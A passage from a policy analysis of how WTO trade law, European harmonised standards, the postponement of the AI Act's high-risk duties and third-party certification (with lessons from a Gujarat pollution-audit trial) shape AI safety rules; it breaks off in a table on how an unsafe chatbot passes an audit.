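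The EU could add that EN 18286 is voluntary, since a provider can prove compliance with Article 17 in another way. *Tuna II* weakens this argument a little. Tuna sellers did not have to use a dolphin-safe label, but the Appellate Body treated the US conditions for the label as mandatory because the law allowed no other claim about dolphin safety. The AI Act differs because it gives providers another route. If that route became so slow or uncertain that nobody used it, the European standard would be mandatory in practice.

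As a standard, EN 18286 also comes under the TBT Agreement's Code of Good Practice. According to Du's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments must make their central standards bodies follow the code and take reasonable measures to get other bodies to do so. Under the code, standards bodies must also build on international standards unless doing so would provide "an insufficient level of protection".

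The EU's best argument is that ISO/IEC 42001 can hardly achieve the aim of Article 17, which is compliance with the Act. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that ISO and IEC's drafting guidelines keep legal compliance out of standards, partly to avoid creating barriers to trade. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because its concept of risk and its purpose differ from the Act's. Under *Sardines*, the complaining country would have to prove that the standard is nevertheless effective and appropriate.

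The EU could also show that it used the relevant parts of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. Smith adds in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft contains notes for companies that already use the international standard. Nothing obvious in EN 18286 stops a company from also following ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the European rule in *Sardines* banned a name that the Codex standard permitted.

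The EU would probably win. The complaining country would have to succeed on each of several points, and it looks very difficult to prove that a standard without safety limits or incident reporting fulfils the purpose of Article 17. But an annex of matching clauses doesn't prove that the drafters started from the international text, so it would help the EU to keep the committee's records of which clauses it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

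A complaint about a testing method could be stronger. If an ISO/IEC method for proving that a neural network is robust worked as well as the EU's own, the EU might have no good reason to require its own.

Two agreements reduce that risk. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC with IEC. Both agreements allow the European and international organisations to divide the work, let one side lead the drafting, and vote on the same text in parallel, as they did with the standard on AI logging. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) credits the Vienna Agreement with reducing the differences between European and global practice.

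Azevedo cites American complaints that these agreements let European standards move quickly into ISO and IEC, which leaves companies elsewhere little chance to influence the early drafts. A text can therefore be international in the legal sense and still reflect mainly European choices. This can be an advantage for a safety requirement, because a strict European clause is easier for every other country to defend once it becomes part of an ISO standard.

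### What governments have said about the AI Act

China is the government that has pressed the EU hardest on the AI Act in the TBT Committee. It raised a formal concern in March 2022, when the Act was still a draft, and Azevedo describes the exchange:

- China said the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU answered that it had to remain valid as technology changed, and that it drew on the definition used by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.
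- China wanted the EU to drop the authorities' right to see source code. The EU replied that they would need to give reasons and that the right was necessary to check high-risk systems.
- From November 2022 China also questioned the conformity checks and the size of the fines. The EU said the fines followed the model of its data protection law.

None of this seems to have changed the Act much. China later stopped asking for a narrower definition, but the final definition was still broad. Both Azevedo and Lachmann found little real discussion of technical solutions.

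Such exchanges have become common. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products in the committee up to summer 2025, 25 of them from 2020 or later. The EU had to answer 16 of them, 14 raised by China and two by the United States. Neither US concern was about the AI Act. China had to answer 19, mostly about cybersecurity. Other governments had raised its cybersecurity law 26 times by November 2025, with no sign that it would change.

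According to Lachmann, no concern about digital trade had led to a formal dispute by the end of 2025. Governments raised further concerns in 2026, again without a formal dispute. In June, China criticized the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act in the WTO's services council and demanded changes to its provisions on "high-risk suppliers", Third World Network reported. The European Parliament wants the WTO to set up a working group on AI, which would give governments another forum for discussion but no new power to settle disputes.

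The lack of disputes is partly due to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore prevent a final ruling by appealing. The EU and China have joined an interim arrangement that replaces these appeals with arbitration, so China could still get a final ruling on the AI Act. The United States has not joined. Lachmann suggests that governments may also hold back because they do not want a ruling against a policy they might use themselves.

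### Source code clauses

Some trade treaties restrict when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) forbids a government to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member. A regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure.

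The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, has an older clause, Article 14.17, which covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The clause lets a government require changes to source code to make software comply with the law but, unlike USMCA, has no exception for investigations. A regulator would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which again involve proving necessity.

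Canada belongs to both agreements. Under USMCA, it could not require every American developer of a medical chatbot to submit its source code before sale. It could demand the code of a particular chatbot if patients reported that it gave wrong doses. It is less clear whether Canada could demand code for a routine inspection before release, because lawyers could argue over whether that counts as a "specific" examination.

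The EU has already narrowed a safety power because of trade commitments. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports on internal Commission documents obtained by the law professor Kristina Irion. They show that the trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act, and that the Commission restricted authorities' and outside auditors' access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. Under the final Act, an authority can see the source code of a high-risk system only if access is necessary to assess compliance, and only if other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

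This is the clearest case so far of trade law weakening an AI safety rule, though the loss is limited. Source code reveals less about a modern AI model than about ordinary software, because much of the model's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, which neither clause mentions. A laboratory can count how many wrong doses a model gives by asking it questions, without seeing any code. The restriction matters more when an auditor wants to know why a system failed or whether it behaves differently during a test.

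The European Parliament's resolution of May 2026 asks that future trade agreements protect the technical access regulators need, and that independent researchers be able to see source code. The resolution does not bind the Commission. A source code clause covering most WTO members looks unlikely for now. Azevedo reports that the countries negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce left the subject out because they could not agree on it.

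### American pressure outside the WTO

The United States has relied less on these treaties than on tariffs. In an August 2025 joint statement on their trade deal, the US and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not agree on which rules counted. In December, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over EU digital rules.

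The pressure continued in 2026. The consumer group Public Citizen criticised USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers, released in March (USTR, 2026), for treating laws that large technology companies dislike as barriers. It noted that the report listed 34 jurisdictions with rules on cross-border data flows, up from 27 a year earlier. When the EU reached a provisional agreement in May to remove duties on American goods, USTR welcomed it but said the EU still had to deal with regulatory matters, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026).

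The best-known target is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a think-tank report, sets out how the US government could respond if talks on that law fail. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government impose tariffs or other restrictions in response to foreign practices it finds unreasonable. The same method would work against the AI Act, though the report is not about that law.

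It is unclear how much this pressure has affected AI rules. The EU postponed its high-risk duties during the threats, but it also had other reasons. The TBT Agreement gives a regulator little protection against such threats. Washington can threaten a tariff without showing that a rule is unnecessary or naming a better alternative, so even a carefully justified rule may become too expensive to keep.

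### How strict a rule can be

Neither the TBT Agreement nor its case law forbids a 0.1% limit on wrong doses. Governments lost the best-known cases because they had exempted a domestic product or reserved a name for a local fish, and Australia kept one of the strictest packaging laws in the world. The source code clauses forbid one way of inspecting software, but they don't limit the level of safety a government can require.

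The agreement mainly adds to the work of justifying a rule. A regulator that wants the 0.1% limit should record what wrong doses do to patients, why 1% would not be enough, which international test methods it used, and why it departed from any others. It should apply the limit to both old and new chatbots and accept reports from competent foreign laboratories. A careful regulator would do most of this anyway.

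A small country may not have the lawyers or the data to defend a limit that the EU could defend easily. A ministry that fears a complaint may also adopt the international text, or write "appropriate" instead of a specific limit, before anyone has objected. Such a decision would not appear in the WTO's records, so trade law may have affected AI rules even though there have been no disputes over AI.

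## Turning a European standard into legal proof of compliance

Once a government has a strict rule that trade law allows, companies need a way to prove they follow it. In the EU, companies that follow a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal get a presumption of conformity. No other jurisdiction has tried to put so many AI safety duties into standards with this kind of legal effect. By late October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request, the effort had produced one cited standard.

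### From request to citation

The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, when it began to limit its laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A standard for the AI Act goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which lists the subjects and sets a deadline. They can refuse it.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standard and the national bodies vote on it. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society.
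3. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act and the request.
4. If the text is good enough, the Commission adopts a decision that cites it in the Official Journal. The decision can exclude clauses that fall short.
5. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the Act. The Commission then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it.

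A restriction leaves the standard available but removes part of its legal effect. In 2015, for example, the Commission cited a safety standard for earth-moving machines but excluded the clause on how well the driver can see. A manufacturer could still follow that clause, but doing so no longer counted as proof that the driver could see well enough.

Consumer groups and trade unions cannot start the objection procedure in step 5. They have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

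The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law. The assessment in step 3 can therefore be only about as strict as the Act. This matters a good deal for AI because Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An official could reject a draft for giving no way to choose that level, but would find it much harder to reject one for leading to a level that is too low.

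The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the Act, so JTC 21 began drafting for a law that was still changing. A second request, C(2025) 3871, replaced the first in June 2025 and was based on the Act's final text. It covers the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties on quality management and conformity assessment. Its deadline was August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

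The first deadline was never realistic. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, a set of slides from 2024, asks how the committee can build solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. Counted from the first request in May 2023, the usual schedule would have ended between May 2026 and May 2028. At that pace, the committee would have finished only its quickest standards before the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and companies would have had a few weeks to apply them.

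### Two rulings that made standards part of EU law

Private organisations write and sell harmonised standards, and for a long time it was unclear whether these standards counted as law. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this question in two cases, neither of which concerned AI.

The first, *James Elliott Construction*, began with cracks in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder had bought crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and sued the supplier. The dispute depended partly on a 2002 European standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret that standard. In October 2016 the Court of Justice answered that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. It gave weight to the Commission's role in starting, supervising and checking the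 standard's development.

If an Irish and a Spanish judge read a clause of an AI standard differently, either can now ask the Court what it means, and the answer applies throughout the EU. The Court could clarify what a word such as "appropriate" requires where a committee had left it undefined. But someone has to bring a case first, and in *Elliott* the answer came 14 years after the standard.

The Court also held that meeting the standard did not decide whether the stone was of proper quality under Irish sales law. The presumption of conformity helps a company with the market authority, but a dissatisfied customer can still sue. An employer who bought a useless hiring program would not lose a contract claim just because the supplier had followed a cited standard.

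In response to the ruling, the Commission wrote guidance for officials who check standards, revised its template for requests, and moved citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. It also became more involved in drafting. When it relied on outside consultants to check finished texts, they often found problems so late that the committee had to start revising again. For AI, the Commission has decided that its own staff will do the final assessment.

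In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Commission refused, mainly to protect copyright. In March 2024 the Court ruled against it and found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards. The European Commission (2024) has since repeated the finding in the preamble of a decision citing a standard for sterile health-care products.

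The Commission reads the second ruling as covering a standard from the day it is cited. Since October 2026, a job applicant or a journalist should therefore be able to request EN 18286, the AI Act's quality management standard, from the Commission without buying it.

### The February 2025 review

About two months before the first deadline, the Commission reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had written for the Act. About a dozen officials from its AI Office and its Joint Research Centre compared the drafts with the checklist that the Commission uses for all harmonised standards. They found three main kinds of fault:

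- The technical requirements had the wrong level of detail. The Commission's account does not explain whether they were too vague or too specific, though its checklist is mainly directed against vagueness.
- The standards did not fit together properly.
- Their structure and scope were wrong in places.

The second fault can remove a requirement even if nobody weakens a clause. A risk management standard might require the maker of a medical chatbot to reduce wrong doses to the level in the accuracy standard, while the accuracy standard requires the maker to use the level from its risk management. Each standard looks complete when read alone, but neither contains a limit.

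The Commission has not published its comments on the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which drafts had which faults, or whether JTC 21 has corrected them. The review does show that slow voting was not the only cause of the delay. If the committee had delivered the drafts on time in April 2025, the Commission would have had good reason to reject at least some of them.

### Which standards exist

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists JTC 21's main projects as of July 2026. The European Parliament confirms that by 21 October only the quality management standard had appeared in the Official Journal.

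| Subject | Text | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; a national draft came out in July |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
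| Accuracy | prEN 18281 for computer vision; ISO/IEC 23282 for language | In development |
| Robustness | No separate draft on the list | In development, or part of another text |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The risk management draft seems the furthest along of those still in development. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), issued it on 1 July in the same form it had used for the public draft of EN 18286.

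Robustness is harder to trace. JTC 21 had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of its trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, but the Luxembourg list uses that number for transparency. The list includes only major projects, so a standard not listed there may still cover robustness. Even so, it is a poor sign that a provider cannot learn from an official summary which document specifies how stable its system has to be.

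Accuracy is covered by two texts, each for a particular technology, which makes sense because a misread X-ray and a mistranslated sentence need different measures. But both titles refer to "evaluation methods", and a method for counting errors might not set a limit on how many are acceptable.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026. Neither the database nor the Parliament's briefing mentions a restriction, but both are brief. To be certain, a provider would need to check the decision itself, where any excluded clause would appear beside the standard's reference.

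The wording of the Act may limit the citation more than the decision does. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes Article 40 as presuming that systems which meet cited standards comply with Articles 9 to 15. Those articles set requirements for the system, such as accuracy and human oversight, whereas EN 18286 covers Article 17, which places a duty on the provider. The Commission clearly believes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17 as well, because it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. But a provider in a dispute over its quality system might first have to argue that the presumption applies. The Act has changed since the request, so the provider would have to check the current text of Article 40.

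Article 17 lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must include, such as a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, and a record of who is responsible for what. EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. A company that sells hiring software would have to decide, for instance, who tests each new version, who can approve a change, and who informs the authorities if the software turns out to discriminate.

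EN 18286 does about as well as ISO/IEC 42001 on the six questions, except that it has a law behind it. Its requirements bind any provider that claims to conform, but they concern the organisation. Its scope mentions no limit for a system, so the provider has to derive limits from the Act, its own risk assessment and JTC 21's unfinished standards. An auditor can check that a test procedure exists and that staff followed it, but that is different from repeating the test. Authorities can demand the records. The Act also prohibits providers from selling a high-risk system that fails the legal requirements, and authorities can order such a system off the market, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable controls on release.

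Following the standard does not prove that a product's results are acceptable. For example, two suppliers of hiring software may both follow it correctly, even though one's program shortlists women at 95% of the rate for men and the other's at 70%. Both have a good quality management system, and each measured its gap on schedule, recorded the result and had the right manager approve it. The records would help an authority find out how the second company came to approve its result, but the authority would need a different standard, or its own judgment, to decide that the gap was too large.

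This text understandably came first. Article 17 is a list of procedures, so the drafters did not need a way to measure accuracy or bias. They could also adapt many clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, though the dispute over that standard had already delayed them.

The order in which the standards are being published is awkward for companies. Article 17 requires the quality system to include the risk management system from Article 9 and to name the technical standards that the provider applies. A company that adopts EN 18286 now can write its risk management procedure before the final risk management standard is available, but it may have to rewrite the procedure afterwards. CEN-CENELEC accurately describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks of a wider set, but the claim in its announcement that the standard "changes everything" is not true while the standards for accuracy, bias and robustness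 are missing.

### How late standards postponed the law

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, more than two months before the Commission cited EN 18286. On that date, therefore, no provider could have relied on a harmonised standard for any part of the Act.

By then legislators had already changed the date on which the duties would begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July and cites the late standards as one reason for the change. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the duties would have begun.

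| Systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for regulated products, and no later than the two dates in the table. The Parliament and the Council kept those two dates but dropped the link to readiness.

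Defenders of the postponement can point out that an honest provider would have faced duties in August 2026 to be "appropriately" accurate and robust, with no agreed method for showing either. A large company could have hired lawyers and taken the risk, while a small one might have withdrawn its product. Pressure to finish by August could also have led JTC 21 to publish standards with the faults the Commission had found in the drafts, and these would have been hard to tighten once companies had built their procedures around them.

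Companies were preparing under these conditions well before the postponement. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 leading European organisations that develop AI, including the language-model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing, to learn how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the planned standards. The paper appeared in March 2025, a month before the first deadline, and was partly meant to tell readers what state the drafts were in. Companies without a seat on a committee could hardly have planned in detail, since they had no general right to see working drafts.

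The interviews are better evidence about the burden on companies than about whether a postponement did more good than harm, because every organisation in the sample develops AI and none represents the people whom a high-risk system might harm. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that EU banks, which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time, but their reaction has the same limitation as evidence.

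The opposing view is that the EU rewarded delay. The companies on the committees got another 12 to 16 months before the duties apply, and CEN and CENELEC faced no penalty for missing two deadlines. Even if no company slowed the work on purpose, members of the next committee will know that late standards led the EU to postpone the duties.

The delay will also have effects beyond the 16 months, because the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. A provider that releases a hiring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to make it meet the requirements. Data protection and equality law still apply, but neither requires the provider to test the program for bias before selling it.

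Fixed dates have one advantage over the Commission's proposal. The duties now start in December 2027 whatever the committee does, so a company that wants a workable standard has a reason to help finish it. That incentive works only if companies believe legislators will not move the date again, and legislators have just moved it with less than a week to spare.

The new timetable is still tight. A company that needs a year to implement a standard would need all the relevant texts by 2 December 2026 to be ready for the first date. Six weeks before that day, only one was available. If the slowest standards take the full five years from the first request, they will appear in May 2028, five months after the duties for hiring and credit scoring begin.

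On balance, some postponement was justified because providers had almost nothing to follow in August 2026. The new law's weakness is that it gave the whole industry more time without settling what would happen if the standards were late again.

### Common specifications, the unused alternative

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission respond to late standards by writing **common specifications**, which are technical requirements that it adopts as binding EU acts. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A system that meets a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a harmonised standard.

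A common specification is slightly harder to avoid than a standard, because a provider that does not follow it has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a specification set a numerical limit, the provider would therefore have to compare its system with that limit, even if it chose another way to comply.

The condition about missed deadlines appears to be met, since CEN and CENELEC missed two. Yet in February 2026 the European Commission said it was not planning to use Article 41 for now, mainly because standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

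Guidance is a weak replacement for a standard because it carries no presumption of conformity. A provider that followed guidance could still have to prove its compliance from the beginning, although an authority would find it awkward to punish it for taking official advice.

The Commission's reluctance to write its own specifications is partly reasonable. It had about a dozen people to review the drafts, and writing specifications would take more people. Officials with little experience of building AI systems could write tests that do not work. If the Commission published a specification shortly before JTC 21 finished a standard on the same subject, companies might also have to prepare twice.

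But the Commission has written common specifications before, including some with the kind of limit that AI standards lack. In 2022 it adopted them for high-risk diagnostic tests, such as those that screen donated blood for HIV. A manufacturer must try a screening test on 5,000 donors, and at least 99.5% of the uninfected ones must test negative, which allows up to 25 false positives. It must also run the test on hundreds of samples known to be infected. Because the rule specifies the measure, the limit and the sample, a manufacturer whose test misses the limit cannot pass by improving its paperwork.

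HIV tests are an easier subject because laboratories know which samples are infected. Nobody has a comparable set of true answers for "appropriate human oversight", but some AI systems can be checked against known answers. Testers can run a program that looks for tumours on scans whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed, and a voice recognition system on recordings of known speakers. The Commission could start with a few narrow subjects like these and leave the general framework to JTC 21.

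A credible threat by the Commission to write its own limit might help even if the Commission never carried it out. At present, a company that dislikes a numerical limit can oppose it in the committee and, if the work stalls, face no limit. If the Commission had announced that it would write its own limit by a certain date, the company would have to compare the committee's number with one over which it had much less influence. By saying early in 2026 that it had no such plans, the Commission gave up most of that pressure while the drafts could still be changed.

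## Checking that certified companies meet the requirement

Whether a committee or the Commission writes a limit, it protects people only if someone checks that products stay within it. This checking is called conformity assessment. A company can check its own product and declare that it complies, it can choose and pay an outside certifier, or a public authority can inspect the product.

### Who checks what under the AI Act

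For most high-risk uses, the company checks itself. European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of that part of the Act, sets out the routes, which come to this:

| System | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
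| Biometrics where standards are missing or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the law requires an outside check | A public market surveillance authority |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU country has approved to check products. The provider can choose any notified body and pays it for the work.

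A provider that checks itself follows Annex VI of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. No outsider has to see the documentation before the product goes on sale. Authorities can demand it afterwards, but by then hiring software may have been used on thousands of job applicants.

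The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the outside check, in which a notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. Naderi and colleagues point out in their presentation for BSI that the notified body must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. On another slide, they say that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. Article 43 contradicts this, and a maker of hiring software that believed the slide might buy an unnecessary audit from a company like BSI.

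For biometrics, harmonised standards also determine whether an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check the system. If JTC 21 adopted a weak clause on false matches in face recognition, providers would face a weaker requirement and could assess their own compliance with it. A biometrics provider that followed only EN 18286 would still need a notified body, because that standard covers the provider's quality system and not the requirements for the AI system.

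The Commission can extend outside checks to the other listed uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-checking works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Capacity is a constraint. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, gives the slow creation of national checking systems as one reason for the delay. Notified bodies that already assess regulated products may also assess the AI in them, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

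Under the same law, a product does not need assessment by a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. If the legislation for that type of product lets manufacturers check their own products, they can still do so, provided they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company can declare that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, or it can hire a certifier to audit it. No public authority takes part unless a law or a public contract provides for it. The certificate records the auditor's conclusion that the company's management system met the standard's clauses within a stated scope, but does not show that anyone outside the company tested a product.

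A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification proposes the scope of the certificate. Suppose it sells a fraud detector to banks and a dosing chatbot to hospitals. It can include only the fraud detector and its team in the management system, pass the audit, and truthfully call itself ISO/IEC 42001 certified. A hospital that doesn't read the scope line on the certificate could easily think the chatbot is covered. EN 18286 reduces this problem by requiring a company's quality system to cover a defined set of AI systems, with evidence for each one.

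Certifiers have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), to give its full title, adds AI rules to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In the final draft, ISO/IEC set out the main ones:

- A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information.
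- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".
- Its audit team must know the client's technical field and how the client uses AI, though no single auditor needs to know everything.
- It must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.
- It must follow an annex on the length of audits, which takes account of how many people work on AI at the client.

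These rules should prevent some bad audits, particularly those in which a certifier assesses its own advice. But the client still picks and pays the certifier, and a certifier that fails too many clients may lose business to one that doesn't. None of the headings in ISO/IEC 42006 concerns testing an AI system.

It is too early to know how these certificates affect companies' conduct. BSI called this "a new certification market" on its page for the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006. Better evidence comes from fields where certifiers have worked for decades.

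### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

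The system's rules included respectable safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval every two years. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the approval of anyone who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

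The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
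4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of them, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

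The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also had average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. This slightly overstates the result, because the trial found a clear reduction only in water pollution.

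The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The pollution cuts that honest reports brought about came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

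The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part.

### Management-system certificates and harm

The Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a limit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company is run. A closer comparison is ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

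Companies choose whether to adopt ISO 9001, so part of the difference may come from management that was already better. ISO 9001 also aims to satisfy customers, not protect workers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider harm to people, so it might do more for safety. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that a well-run company is a safe one, because the certified companies' business results improved much more clearly than their injury records.

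An audit of a company's quality system can miss serious faults in its product, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with industrial silicone that it was not allowed to use. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved PIP's quality system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices unless they had evidence of a problem. EU law on medical devices now requires surprise visits. A dishonest AI company could deceive auditors in the same way with less effort, by documenting one version of a model and selling another.

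### How far the Gujarat reforms would work for AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications and length of service failed to prevent false reports, which is a reason not to expect too much from similar rules for AI certifiers.

Back-checks would deter false reports in AI too. If a certifier falsified reports for 15 clients, and each report had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be back-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For this to deter the certifier, someone would also have to punish it when a back-check disagreed with its report.

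But a back-check works only if two people can measure whether a company meets the requirement. If a standard allows a chatbot to get at most 0.1% of doses wrong, a back-checker can ask the same version of the model 2,995 new questions. This is easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution could change between the audit and the back-check, provided the company keeps the version unchanged and gives the checker access. If a standard requires an "effective" risk process, a second auditor can only give another opinion on whether the process is effective. The Gujarat reforms would therefore help most with performance requirements, which AI standards mostly lack.

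Randomly assigning auditors every year may also work less well for AI. An auditor can sample a chimney's emissions in a day but may need weeks to understand how a company builds and updates its models. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for more than a year.

### How an unsafe system passes an honest audit

Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot accepts a 2% rate of wrong doses because a nurse reads every answer. The company asks the chatbot 500 dosing questions and finds 6 wrong doses, or 1.2%. A certifier then audits it against ISO/IEC 42001.

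| What the auditor asks | What the company shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did you set criteria for acceptable risk? | An approved limit of 2% | Conforms |
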